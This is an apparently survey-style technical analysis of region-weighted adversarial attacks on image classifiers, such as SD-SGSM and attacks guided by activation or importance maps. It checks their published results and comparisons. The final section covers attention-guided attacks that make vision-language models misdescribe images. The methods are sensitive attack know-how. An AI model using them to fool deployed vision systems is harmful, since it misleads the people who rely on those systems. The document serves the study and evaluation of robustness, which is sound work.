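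There is no standard algorithm for two-stage attacks. *CSFAdv* locates a critical region by combining coarse and fine maps of the image's content, then optimises a perturbation guided by that region. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Stealth Preservation* (2024) adds a mask for the most vulnerable regions to an iterative attack with momentum. *DDSA* (2026) attacks sequences of images and selects frames as well as regions, since many frames show little change. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2022) uses "two-stage" differently, for a method whose second stage reshapes the noise from an initial attack to make the picture look better.

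SD-SGSM is the scheme closest to FGSM with a regional enhancement. *A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes single-step and iterative versions of SD-SGSM.

### How SD-SGSM builds a perturbation

The single-step version works as follows:

1. Divide the image into square patches that do not overlap. Blank out one patch at a time by setting its values to 0, and run the model on each altered copy.
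2. Score each patch by how much the output changes.
3. Give the sensitive region a limit of $\varepsilon_{\text{strong}}$ and the background a smaller limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{weak}}$.
4. Compute the loss gradient *g* at the original image, and set the change to each value to $\alpha\tanh(\omega g_i)$. Here α is the step size and ω controls how quickly the hyperbolic tangent levels off.
5. Clip each change to the limit for its region, and clip the resulting image to the range from 0 to 1.

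If $\varepsilon_i$ is the limit that applies to value *i*, steps 4 and 5 amount to

$$x'_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x_i + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon_i,\,\varepsilon_i]}\big(\alpha\tanh(\omega g_i)\big)\Big).$$

A single step cannot make a change larger than α, so α must be larger than the background limit for the sensitive region to receive extra perturbation.

The score for patch *k* is the distance between two lists of logits,

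$$\Delta_k = \|f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\|_2 ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image with patch *k* blanked out. Xu and colleagues took the idea from Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of images in 2014 to see which ones a network relied on.

Xu and colleagues describe two rules for selecting sensitive patches. One selects any patch whose $\Delta_k$ exceeds a threshold, and the other selects the patch that lowers the probability of the correct class the most when blanked out. These rules can disagree, because blanking out a patch may change the logits a lot while making the correct class more probable. The descriptions also differ on whether the larger limit covers only the top patch or includes neighbouring patches that respond strongly. This affects any comparison of perturbation size because it determines how many pixels receive the extra perturbation.

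Blanking out a patch also doesn't measure exactly how much a gradient attack can change a class score there. Let $h_i$ be the slope of the score with respect to input value $x_i$. To first order, blanking out the patch changes the score by $-\sum h_i x_i$, while an FGSM step aimed at that score can change it by $\varepsilon\sum|h_i|$ within the same patch. Suppose two patches each contain two values of brightness 0.5, with slopes of 3 and −3 in the first patch and 1 and 1 in the second. Blanking out the first patch leaves the score unchanged and blanking out the second lowers it by 1, so the scan ranks the second higher. But an FGSM step can change the score by 6ε in the first patch and only 2ε in the second. Blanking out a patch that is already black changes nothing, so the scan rates it exactly 0, however steep its slopes are.

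The attack already computes the gradient, so it could rank patches by the sum of $|g_i|$ without running the model again. Blanking patches might still find regions where large changes have effects that the local gradient misses. Xu and colleagues did not compare the two rankings.

### What two limits can gain

Suppose that the background limit is 4/255, that a quarter of the pixels have a limit of 8/255, and that every value moves by its full limit in the direction of the gradient's sign. In units of 1/255, the root-mean-square change is

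$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 4^2 + 0.25 \times 8^2} = \sqrt{28} \approx 5.29 .$$

A uniform change of 5.29/255 has the same $\ell_2$ size, about 1.15 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Which of the two raises the loss more depends on where the gradient is large. Let *s* be the share of the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm that lies in the enhanced quarter. The first-order gain of the two-level perturbation is

$$\frac{4(1-s) + 8s}{255}\,\|g\|_1 = \frac{4+4s}{255}\,\|g\|_1 ,$$

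and that of the uniform one is $5.29\,\|g\|_1/255$. The two-level version is ahead if *s* is more than about 32%.

| Share of gradient in the enhanced quarter | Gain, in units of $\lVert g\rVert_1/255$ | Relative to uniform 5.29/255 | Relative to uniform 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 83% | 55% |
| 25% | 5.0 | 94% | 63% |
| 32% | 5.3 | 100% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 113% | 75% |
| 75% | 7.0 | 132% | 88% |

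For a region that covers a fraction *q* of the image and has *r* times the background limit, the break-even share is

$$s^* = \frac{\sqrt{1+q(r^2-1)}-1}{r-1} .$$

Doubling the limit on one sixteenth of the image increases the L2 norm of the perturbation by 9.0%. To justify the extra allowance, the average gradient magnitude in that region must be 44% larger than the average over the whole image, compared with 29% larger when the region is a quarter of the image.

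Real gradients may not meet this condition. Cheng and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.6 on ImageNet networks, which implies that some gradient entries are much larger than others, but not that the large ones lie close together. If the large entries are scattered evenly, each quarter of the image holds about 25% of the gradient, and the two-level perturbation gains about 6% less than a uniform one of equal $\ell_2$ size.

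If the only constraint is a max-norm limit of 8/255, FGSM is optimal to first order, so a uniform 8/255 change has a larger first-order gain than the two-level version unless the enhanced quarter contains the entire gradient. Any advantage for the two-level version must then come from curvature. For example, the full step might overshoot, and a weaker background perturbation might prevent that, but a smaller uniform step might too.

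### Replacing the sign with a hyperbolic tangent

Unlike the sign function, the hyperbolic tangent produces small steps for small gradients and approaches a full step as the gradients grow. In an illustration by Xu and colleagues with ω = 5, a gradient of 0.05 produces 0.245 of a full step and a gradient of 0.2 produces 0.762.

The appendix to *A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* proves that, for small ω, a tanh step has a smaller $\ell_2$ size than an FGSM step with the same first-order gain, unless all the gradient entries have the same magnitude. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the tanh step is nearly proportional to the gradient. The ratio of its size to that of the FGSM step is then the cosine between the gradient and its sign, which can't exceed 1.

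That proof puts no limit on individual changes. To match FGSM's gain, the step proportional to the gradient needs a largest change of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\max_i|g_i|\;\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2^2} \ge \varepsilon ,$$

with equality only if all the non-zero entries have the same magnitude. In the linear example with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and ε = 0.2, the matching step has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.34 instead of 0.40, but it changes one input by 0.27. Clipping that change to 0.2 reduces the fall in the score from 1.30 to 1.08. SD-SGSM does clip, so the proof doesn't show that it matches FGSM's gain with a smaller perturbation.

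The tangent also makes the step depend on the overall size of the gradient, which is usually tiny when a model is confident in the correct class. With ω = 5, a gradient of 0.002 produces 1% of a full step. Unless ω is large or the attack rescales the gradient first, the images the model classifies most confidently get the weakest perturbations. The published sizes fit this explanation, because with the tangent the standard deviation of the $\ell_2$ size across images rose from 0.040 to 0.179, although the average size fell.

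### The single-step results

Xu and colleagues tested each component separately on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, which had 96% accuracy on unperturbed images. Their success rate is the share of all tested images, including those the model had already misclassified, whose predicted label changes. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

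| Single-step attack | Success rate | Average $\ell_2$ size | Max norm | SSIM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.6% | 1.724 | 0.0314 | 0.923 | 0.010 |
| Tanh only | 82.1% | 1.432 | 0.0314 | 0.943 | 0.011 |
| Regional limits only | 83.6% | 1.752 | 0.0549 | 0.921 | 0.083 |
| Both (SD-SGSM) | 83.2% | 1.466 | 0.0549 | 0.941 | 0.081 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two components complement each other, because regional limits raise the success rate and the tangent makes the perturbation smaller. The perturbation is clearly smaller, but the success rate rises by only about one percentage point.

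A gain that small may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 images for their ten-step comparison. If they used the same number here, one point is ten images, and the standard error of a success rate near 83% is about 1.2 points. But both attacks presumably ran on the same images, so the uncertainty depends on how many images only one attack succeeded on. If regional FGSM alone succeeded on 15 images and FGSM alone on 5, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 40 and 30, chance would produce it more than a quarter of the time. The overall success rates are compatible with either case.

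A more serious problem is that the reported perturbation sizes exceed the stated limit. Xu and colleagues state that no pixel in either region changes by more than 8/255. Ordinary FGSM already moves every value by the full 8/255, so regional FGSM can't have a larger $\ell_2$ size under that rule. Yet its average $\ell_2$ size was 1.752, compared with 1.724 for ordinary FGSM. It was larger because both regional variants had a max norm of 0.0549 (14/255), which is 75% above the common limit of 0.0314 (8/255).

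The average $\ell_2$ sizes give some idea of which limits the attack used, but they alone can't distinguish between two quite different attacks. A change of 8/255 everywhere, raised to 14/255 on a single 4 × 4 patch, would only add to FGSM and would increase its $\ell_2$ size from 1.724 to 1.752, exactly the published figure. A change of 6/255 everywhere, raised to 14/255 on three 8 × 8 patches, would give 1.751, which is almost as close, but it would also weaken the change outside the patches.

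No uniform perturbation matches the regional one in both norms, so a fair test would need two FGSM runs, one at about 8.13/255 to match regional FGSM's $\ell_2$ size and one at 14/255 to match its max norm. A uniform step of about 6.8/255 would match the $\ell_2$ size of the full SD-SGSM attack. The ablation includes FGSM only at 8/255, so it doesn't show whether SD-SGSM's smaller perturbation is an improvement. The ImageNet results of Kurakin and colleagues showed that FGSM's success rate often changes little with ε, so FGSM at 6.8/255 might also have scored close to 82.6%.

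Another useful test would be to apply the larger limit to a randomly chosen patch, which none of the four configurations does. If that also raised the success rate by one point, the improvement would come from the larger perturbation, not from finding a sensitive region.

Xu and colleagues also show images in which the strongest perturbations overlap the regions that the scan identified as sensitive. Some overlap is guaranteed because the attack allows larger changes in those regions, so the images don't show that they were the right regions to attack.

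### The ten-step results

At every step, the iterative version recomputes the gradient and clips the total change to the regional limits. Xu and colleagues compared it with established attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing ten steps and a budget of 8/255 for PGD. They also compared it with three minimum-norm attacks: DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB, which searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary.

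| Attack | Success rate | Average $\ell_2$ size | Max norm | SSIM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 1.280 | 0.0314 | 0.955 | 0.094 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.3% | 0.355 | 0.0100 | 0.996 | 0.051 |
| DeepFool | 99.6% | 0.205 | 0.0248 | 0.998 | 0.194 |
| FAB | 99.9% | 0.181 | 0.0041 | 0.999 | 0.717 |
| SD-SGSM | 99.4% | 0.729 | 0.0157 | 0.983 | 0.181 |

Xu and colleagues' main claim is that SD-SGSM nearly matches PGD's success rate with a 43% smaller $\ell_2$ perturbation. But they set both of SD-SGSM's limits to 4/255 for this test, which matches the reported max norm of 0.0157, so sensitive regions were allowed no extra perturbation. They therefore tested a uniform iterative attack with tanh steps and half of PGD's max-norm budget.

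Halving the budget could explain the whole reduction in size. If no value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by more than 4/255, the $\ell_2$ size can't exceed 0.87, which is 32% below PGD's 1.280. If PGD's perturbation shrank in proportion to its budget, its $\ell_2$ size at 4/255 would be 0.64, smaller than SD-SGSM's 0.729. The comparison has no PGD run at 4/255, so it can't separate the effect of the tangent from that of the smaller budget.

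PGD would probably have done well with a limit of 4/255. FAB succeeded on 99.9% of the images with an average max norm of 0.0041, about a quarter of that limit, so most of these images had adversarial examples well within it. Ten PGD steps could plausibly reach a success rate near 100%, but this would need to be tested.

The results for the minimum-norm attacks also weaken the claim that SD-SGSM offers the best balance. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on one image fewer out of 1,000 than SD-SGSM, with less than half the $\ell_2$ size, a smaller average max norm and less than a third of the running time. DeepFool succeeded on two images more than SD-SGSM and took slightly longer, with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.205. SD-SGSM's larger perturbations are to be expected, since it uses much of its allowed perturbation even on easy images, but the other two attacks are better options for an attacker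 who wants small $\ell_2$ changes.

Two iterative attacks with momentum, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, succeeded on every image in a further comparison, with $\ell_2$ sizes of 1.517 and 1.541. Xu and colleagues describe a common limit of 8/255 for this test as well, but SD-SGSM presumably used 4/255 again, because its success rate, $\ell_2$ size and SSIM are the same as in the table above. They also say that SD-SGSM's 99.4% success rate is not significantly different from 100%. If all the attacks ran on the same 1,000 images, SD-SGSM failed on six where the others succeeded, and two equally good attacks would produce such a lopsided result only about 3% of the time. This six-image difference can be stronger evidence than the ten-image gain in the single-step test, because here every disagreement is known to have favored the other attacks.

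The abstract reports a success rate of 99.9% and an SSIM of 0.947 for SD-SGSM, which match neither result in the tables. The tables give 83.2% and 0.941 for the single-step attack, and 99.4% and 0.983 for the ten-step attack. The journal received the paper on 4 January 2026 and published a revised version on 9 February, so the abstract may contain figures from an earlier draft.

### The cost of the scan

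SD-SGSM needs one gradient evaluation for the step, plus a forward pass for every patch it blanks out. Dividing a 32 × 32 image into 8 × 8 patches gives sixteen of these forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly one to two times as long as a forward pass, so scanning the patches takes about as long as five to eight more gradient evaluations. With 4 × 4 patches, the scan needs 64 forward passes, equivalent to about 21 to 32 gradient evaluations.

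The scan added about 0.07 seconds per image, as long as seven runs of FGSM take, which is consistent with sixteen patches. The smaller patches are also possible, because a graphics processor can run many blanked copies of an image in parallel.

At higher resolution, the amount of computation depends on the number of patches. A 224 × 224 image contains 784 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Keeping the number at sixteen would require patches of 56 × 56 pixels, which may be too large to isolate a face or an eye.

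"Single-step" therefore describes how many times SD-SGSM updates the image, not how much computation it needs. Its running time is closer to PGD's. In the two sets of results, single-step SD-SGSM took 0.081 seconds per image and succeeded on 83.2% of images, while ten-step PGD took 0.094 seconds and succeeded on all of them. PGD also had a smaller $\ell_2$ size (1.280 compared with 1.466), a smaller max norm (8/255 compared with 14/255) and a higher SSIM. It took 16% longer, but would probably have kept most of its lead with two fewer steps.

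Ten-step SD-SGSM took 0.087 seconds longer than PGD, slightly more than the time the scan added to the single-step attack. The ten-step version seems to have scanned every image even though the two limits were equal and the scan's result made no difference.

### Class activation maps

Estimating which regions matter takes less computation with a class activation map. The later layers of a convolutional network contain grids of features that roughly preserve the layout of the image. Weighting each feature by its influence on a class score and adding the weighted grids together produces a coarse heat map. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, however many regions the image contains. A white-box attack can reuse the forward pass that FGSM already makes.

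In 2024, Xia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used these maps to weight the steps of an iterative attack. They took the sign of the gradient from one network, ResNet-50, and class activation maps from three others. Each pixel's weight $M_i$ was its highest value in the three maps. With a basic step size of α, the change at each step was

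$$\lambda\,\alpha\,w\,M_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.75,\; w = 2 \text{ for untargeted attacks.}$$

Here *g* is a running average of gradients that includes momentum. If the map runs from 0 to 1, as such maps usually do, a pixel with the highest weight moves by one and a half times the basic step and a pixel with zero weight doesn't move at all. The scheme therefore has no uniform baseline, but it still concentrates perturbation where the networks seem most sensitive.

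Xia and colleagues attacked images that the networks had classified correctly, limiting the perturbation to a max-norm of 16/255. After ten steps, the weighted attack and a fixed-step attack both fooled ResNet-50 every time. On twelve other networks, including the three that supplied the maps, the weighted attack had an average success rate of 64%, compared with 49% for the fixed-step attack.

That difference doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The success rates listed for the fixed step are identical to those of another attack in the paper, which uses a different kind of momentum and lacks an additional loss term. In a narrower test on one network, adding only the weights and keeping the loss the same raised the success rate after seven steps from 53.3% to 65.8%.

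Even there, the attacks had the same budget but could make changes of different sizes. The basic step was 1/500, or about half a brightness level, so ten fixed steps could change a value by at most 5.1/255. The weighted attack could change it by up to 7.7/255 where the map was strongest. Both limits were well below 16/255. Xia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of targeted attacks, where *w* was 4, that the weighted perturbations were larger in the early rounds.

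Their round-by-round results suggest that this matters. On one network, the weighted attack led a strong momentum attack by 83.3% to 70.0% after ten rounds, but both reached 86.7% after twenty. Longer steps would produce this pattern by getting the attack to the same result in fewer rounds. Better-placed steps could too, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

Xia and colleagues also used random weights as a control, which could have shown whether the location of the perturbation mattered. Uniformly distributed random weights gave success rates of 43% on ResNet-18 and 50% on ResNet-34, below both the fixed step and the maps. But the listed success rate is exactly zero on six other networks and 16% to 50% on the remaining four that did not supply the gradient. Because the split is so sharp, the zeros look more like missing runs than real results.

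Their most informative test compares perturbation sizes at equal success rates. When the weighted attack and the strong momentum attack both had an average success rate of 71%, the weighted attack had an SSIM of 0.85 and the momentum attack 0.81. The listed $\ell_2$ sizes are 158.6 and 182.6, a difference of 13%, but these are squared sizes, since they equal the mean squared error multiplied by the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image. The weighted attack's actual $\ell_2$ size was about 7% smaller, a modest gain, but one that larger steps can't explain.

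The maps added little to the running time. For untargeted attacks with comparable success, Xia and colleagues report 1.39 seconds per image for the weighted attack and 1.64 for the strong momentum attack. A simpler momentum attack took 0.54 seconds.

### Masks based on the image alone

An attacker can also choose regions without using the model. In *Integrating Single-Shot Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) with Classical Image Processing Techniques*, Hassan, Younis and colleagues divided each image into 5 × 5 blocks and measured how much the brightness varied in each. They used a threshold to remove the smoother areas, then multiplied the FGSM perturbation by the resulting mask. Other versions of the mask used entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are, or the fine detail in a wavelet transform. The idea is that people notice noise less in busy parts of a picture.

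FGSM changed the label assigned by the network Inception v3 on 78.1% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With the same ε, the variance mask reduced this to 74.8%, the entropy mask to 72.8% and the wavelet mask to 76.1%. With so many images, even the smallest of these differences is much larger than sampling error. The first-order argument predicts such losses when a mask weakens part of an FGSM perturbation and adds nothing elsewhere.

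In one small exception, the wavelet mask raised the success rate on the network VGG-16 from 97.1% to 97.8%, a difference also too large to be sampling error. If the perturbations came from VGG-16's own gradients and the mask only reduced them, then smaller perturbations worked better here, and curvature must be the reason.

Hassan and colleagues describe the masked images as much closer to the originals, with an average SSIM of up to 0.88, compared with 0.62 for plain FGSM. However, that best score and the success rates reported for the variance and entropy masks come from different attacks. The 0.88 comes from the strictest threshold and a separate ε for each colour channel, while the success rates come from the loosest thresholds, where the entropy mask left the mean squared error about the same as for plain FGSM.

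## Moving perturbation to important pixels when the total is fixed

SD-SGSM and the map-weighted attacks added extra perturbation to sensitive regions, so their results don't separate the effect of the perturbation's location from the effect of its size. A cleaner test is to fix the total perturbation and let the attacker only redistribute it. Whether redistribution can help depends on the norm used to measure the total.

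### The best allocation under each norm

To first order, the best step under a max-norm budget is FGSM's, which changes every value by the same amount, and the best step under an $\ell_2$ budget is proportional to the gradient. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the rule for $\ell_1$, which is to put the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient, because a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at every value.

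A limit on each value spreads the $\ell_1$ solution out. Let $d_i$ be the size of the change to value *i*, made in the direction of its gradient's sign. If $d_i$ can be at most $E_i$, there are *D* values, and the average change can be at most *b*, the problem becomes

$$\max_{d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{D}|g_i|\,d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0\le d_i\le E_i,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{D} d_i\le Db .$$

The best rule is to perturb the value with the largest gradient up to the limit, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. Under any other allocation, moving some perturbation from a value with a smaller gradient to one with a larger gradient that is still below the limit would raise the loss. With an average of 4/255 and a limit of 12/255, a third of the values reach the limit and the rest stay unchanged.

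The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and a score of 0.8 shows how much the rules differ when each makes a total change of 0.4.

| Allocation | Largest change | $\ell_2$ size | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Proportional to the gradient | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Largest gradients first, limit 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Everything on one value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

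The other three allocations flip the label, but the equal allocation does not. However, the $\ell_2$ size rises down the table as the score falls, so only the $\ell_1$ total is the same for all four.

The same trade-off applies to images. If the gradient entries followed a bell curve centred on zero, the third with the largest magnitudes would hold about 63% of the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. Changing only the corresponding pixel values, by 12/255 each, would give 1.88 times the first-order gain of a uniform 4/255 change. However, the $\ell_2$ size would also be 1.73 times as large, and the gain would be only about 8% more than that of a uniform change with the same $\ell_2$ size.

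Even without a separate limit, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. *Mind the box* (2021) proves that this range alone makes the best $\ell_1$ step less sparse, by an amount that depends on the gradient and the image. *GeoDA* (2020) uses a similar filling rule without access to gradients. It estimates the direction of the decision boundary and pushes the most influential values to the ends of their range.

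The best single step can work poorly in an iterative attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the pure $\ell_1$ step changes only one value at a time, so the attack can get stuck repeatedly choosing a value that has already reached 0 or 1. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) spread each step over more of the values with the largest gradients, which worked far better on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

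### Steering an attack with an importance map

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested allocation directly. They set the average change to at most 4/255 and gave each image location its own limit, drawn at random around 12/255. Unlike SD-SGSM, their attack gets no higher limit in sensitive regions. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's logit at the original image, and average its magnitude over the three colour channels at each location.
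2. Cap the top 0.5% of these scores so that a few spikes don't dominate, then rescale the scores to average 1. The result is the importance map *M*, which stays fixed from here on.
3. Start from a random perturbation. At each step, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss plus a reward for placing perturbation where *M* is high.
4. Move every value by the same small amount in the direction of the sign of a running average of these gradients.
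5. Clip each change to its limit and each pixel to the valid range. If the total is still too large, project the perturbation onto the $\ell_1$ budget, which subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets the smallest ones to zero.

After 50 steps, the attack returns the perturbation that gave a wrong class the largest margin over the correct one. The experiment therefore tests how an iterative attack allocates perturbation among pixels and does not measure single-step speed.

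Apart from a small smoothing term, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{Db}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(M_i-1)\,|\delta_i| ,$$

and a weight λ sets its strength relative to the loss. Suppose one location has an importance of 3 and another 0.5. Their factors in the sum are +2 and −0.5, so moving perturbation from the second to the first raises the reward. A uniform perturbation has a reward of exactly zero, whatever its size, because *M* averages 1. Subtracting 1, which Shirian and Vadaei call centring, therefore stops the attack from earning a reward by enlarging every change.

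### Results with the same total

Shirian and Vadaei attacked ten models trained to resist adversarial examples, three each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. They counted only images that the model had classified correctly, between 6,734 and 9,368 for each CIFAR model and 1,000 for each ImageNet model. The baselines were two versions of APGD and another iterative attack, PMA, whose loss compares class probabilities. Each ran for 50 steps from one starting point, under the same limits.

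| Dataset | Strongest baseline, average success | With the map, average success | Baselines' share in top tenth of locations | Share with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.37% | 20.25% | about 11% | 28.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.15% | 33.76% | about 11% | 24.65% |
| ImageNet | 31.63% | 44.45% | about 11% | 20.25% |

The guided attack beat the best baseline on every model, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain this, since all 30 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The attack also used slightly less of the $\ell_1$ budget than the baselines did, with an average change between 3.91/255 and 3.97/255.

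The most important tenth of locations received between 19% and 30% of the perturbation across the ten models. A location with a limit of 12/255 can change by at most three times the average, so a tenth of the image can hold at most about 30% of the total. In a separate run on one CIFAR-10 model, the top fifth of locations held 57% of the perturbation, close to the maximum of about 60%. On CIFAR-10, the attack therefore came close to the first-order rule of filling the most important locations first, using the fixed map in place of the current gradient.

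Calculating the map takes one extra backward pass, so the guided attack uses 51 instead of 50. When Shirian and Vadaei replaced one attack step with the map calculation on three test models, the success rates stayed the same. The guided attack used 103 forward passes and PMA used 102, but APGD used only 53. On CIFAR-10 the guided attack took about 40% longer than APGD, enough time for APGD to run some twenty more steps.

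Other measures of size also differed. On CIFAR-10, the average max norm was 16.8/255 with the map and between 10.8/255 and 11.9/255 for the baselines. SSIM fell from about 0.98 to 0.955 with the map. The effective share of locations that carried the perturbation fell from about 84% for two of the baselines to 40% with the map, which suggests an $\ell_2$ size roughly 40% larger. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge the extra visible distortion and claim an advantage only for a fixed $\ell_1$ total.

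### Separating the map from the concentration

A higher success rate could come from putting perturbation in the right places or merely from distributing it unevenly. Shirian and Vadaei distinguished between these explanations by testing altered maps on one model per dataset, using 1,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 500 for ImageNet.

| Map | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-100 success | ImageNet success | Share in top tenth, CIFAR-10 |
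|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Real, without centring | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| Randomly rearranged | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Real | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the real map added 9.4 points and a randomly rearranged one added 4.0, so over 40% of the gain did not depend on knowing which locations mattered. That share was about 30% on CIFAR-100 and 40% on ImageNet. SD-SGSM's experiments lacked this control, and these results show how much a random region can contribute.

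Even a random map helps, which is surprising because to first order it should move perturbation towards important and unimportant locations equally often. The last column shows that, with the random map, the truly important tenth of locations held 13.7% of the perturbation instead of 10.7%. This may be because the reward pushes the change towards zero wherever the map is below average, and the change remains only if the loss gradient there is strong enough to counteract it. The reward would therefore remove perturbation mainly from places where it had little effect, even when the map is meaningless.

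The inverted map's results fit this account. Although the map penalises the most important locations, the top 1% of locations by importance still received 1.35% of the perturbation on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.16% without a map.

Smoothing the map preserved most of the gain, which matters for attacks that enhance whole regions, but the sharper map still did better. Sensitive pixels in these models must cluster to some extent, because blurring the map would have erased the differences between regions if those pixels had been scattered evenly over the image.

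The failure without centring probably comes from how the attack searches. When an attack uses its whole $\ell_1$ budget, centring subtracts 1 from every importance score and so changes the reward only by a constant, which leaves the best allocation the same. But the uncentred reward pushes every change further from zero. If that push outweighs the loss gradient, each change grows by the same step and the projection then removes the same amount from each. The random starting perturbation would remain almost unchanged, which would explain both the nearly uniform allocation and a success rate below that of the attack with no map.

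Success also falls when the reward is too strong. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 10.2% at λ = 0 to 20.6% at λ = 0.35, then fell to 14.7% at λ = 1. Between λ = 0.35 and λ = 1, the share of the perturbation in the top tenth of pixels rose only from 28.2% to 30.2%, because the limits left little room for more. That increase is so small that the drop in success more likely came from the reward overriding the loss gradient and locking changes into directions that no longer helped.

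On ImageNet, the best tested setting was λ = 0.75, which gave 43.0%. Shirian and Vadaei had chosen 0.2 beforehand on separate images and kept it, although it gave only 36.8%. The published ImageNet gains may therefore be smaller than those possible with the map.

Adding the map raised the success rate on all three datasets with all four losses tested, not just cross-entropy. The largest increase on CIFAR-10 was from 11.7% to 23.1%, with a loss based on the gap between logits.

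### A stronger attack without a map

The baselines spread their perturbation almost evenly, which uses an $\ell_1$ budget poorly. $\ell_1$-APGD, the attack that *Mind the box* introduced, is a harder comparison. It adjusts the number of values that each step changes and chooses them from the current gradient, so it concentrates perturbation without a separate map. Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to their limits and tested it on three of the ten models.

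| Dataset and model | Best baseline | With the map | Adapted $\ell_1$-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.3% | 18.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.2% | 36.0% | 69.0% |

The map closed a fifth to about a third of the gap between the best baseline and $\ell_1$-APGD. So Shirian and Vadaei present it as a way to improve attacks like the baselines, and don't claim to have the strongest $\ell_1$ attack.

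Their results without individual limits are more damaging to the guided attack. On the same CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on 18.0% of images with a total $\ell_1$ budget of about 48, while the standard $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 84.0% with a budget of 12. Shirian and Vadaei warn against using these runs to measure the effect of the limits, because the budgets differ. The runs do support the conclusion that the guided attack missed successful perturbations on most of the images, since every perturbation that $\ell_1$-APGD could use was also available to the guided attack.

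The map-guided search may be the weak point. Removing the individual limits can't lower an ideal attacker's success rate, but it lowered the guided attack's rate on the CIFAR-10 test model from 19.6% to 18.3%. A fixed map and equal-sized sign steps may be badly suited to finding the few very large changes that an $\ell_1$ budget allows.

### Fixed and recomputed maps

A map of important pixels computed on the original image may become outdated as the attack changes the image. Two 2026 studies of vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, are relevant to this problem. Both set max-norm budgets and estimate importance from attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to a later calculation.

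Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, studied SAGA, a targeted attack meant to make a model describe an image as something else. SAGA computes its attention map once and follows a preset order from the most prominent regions to less prominent ones. An attack succeeded if another language model scored the description's similarity to the target text above 0.5.

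Across four models, SAGA's average success rate was 49%, compared with 35% for a version that stayed on a single region. Kwak and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in attention once an attack has weakened the first region. However, the same result would be expected under a max-norm budget even without that shift, because an attack confined to one region leaves the allowance everywhere else unused.

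A second test kept the schedule and changed the regions. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, success was 51.8% with high-attention regions, 47.2% with random ones and 46.2% with low-attention ones. On the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, the figures were 64.8%, 62.9% and 60.5%. Choosing high-attention regions added about two to five points over choosing at random, much less than the 14 points gained by moving between regions. With 1,000 images, a two-point difference could be due to chance.

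With the same max-norm budget and 300 iterations, SAGA had a higher success rate than M-Attack, which selects regions at random, on all ten models tested. Its perturbations were also about 11% smaller in $\ell_2$ norm. Kwak and colleagues never recomputed the map, so their experiments show only that a fixed map can be useful if the attacked region moves.

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did test recomputation. Its attack targets the part of the model that converts an image into internal features, and uses attention to weight those features in the loss. It recalculates the weights once, after 50 of its 150 steps. The measure is the percentage drop in the model's task score, here for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a max-norm budget of 4/255.

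| Task | Weights fixed, 150 steps | Weights recomputed once, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning, COCO | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Captioning, Flickr30k | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Questions about text in images, TextVQA | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 54.4% | 56.4% |

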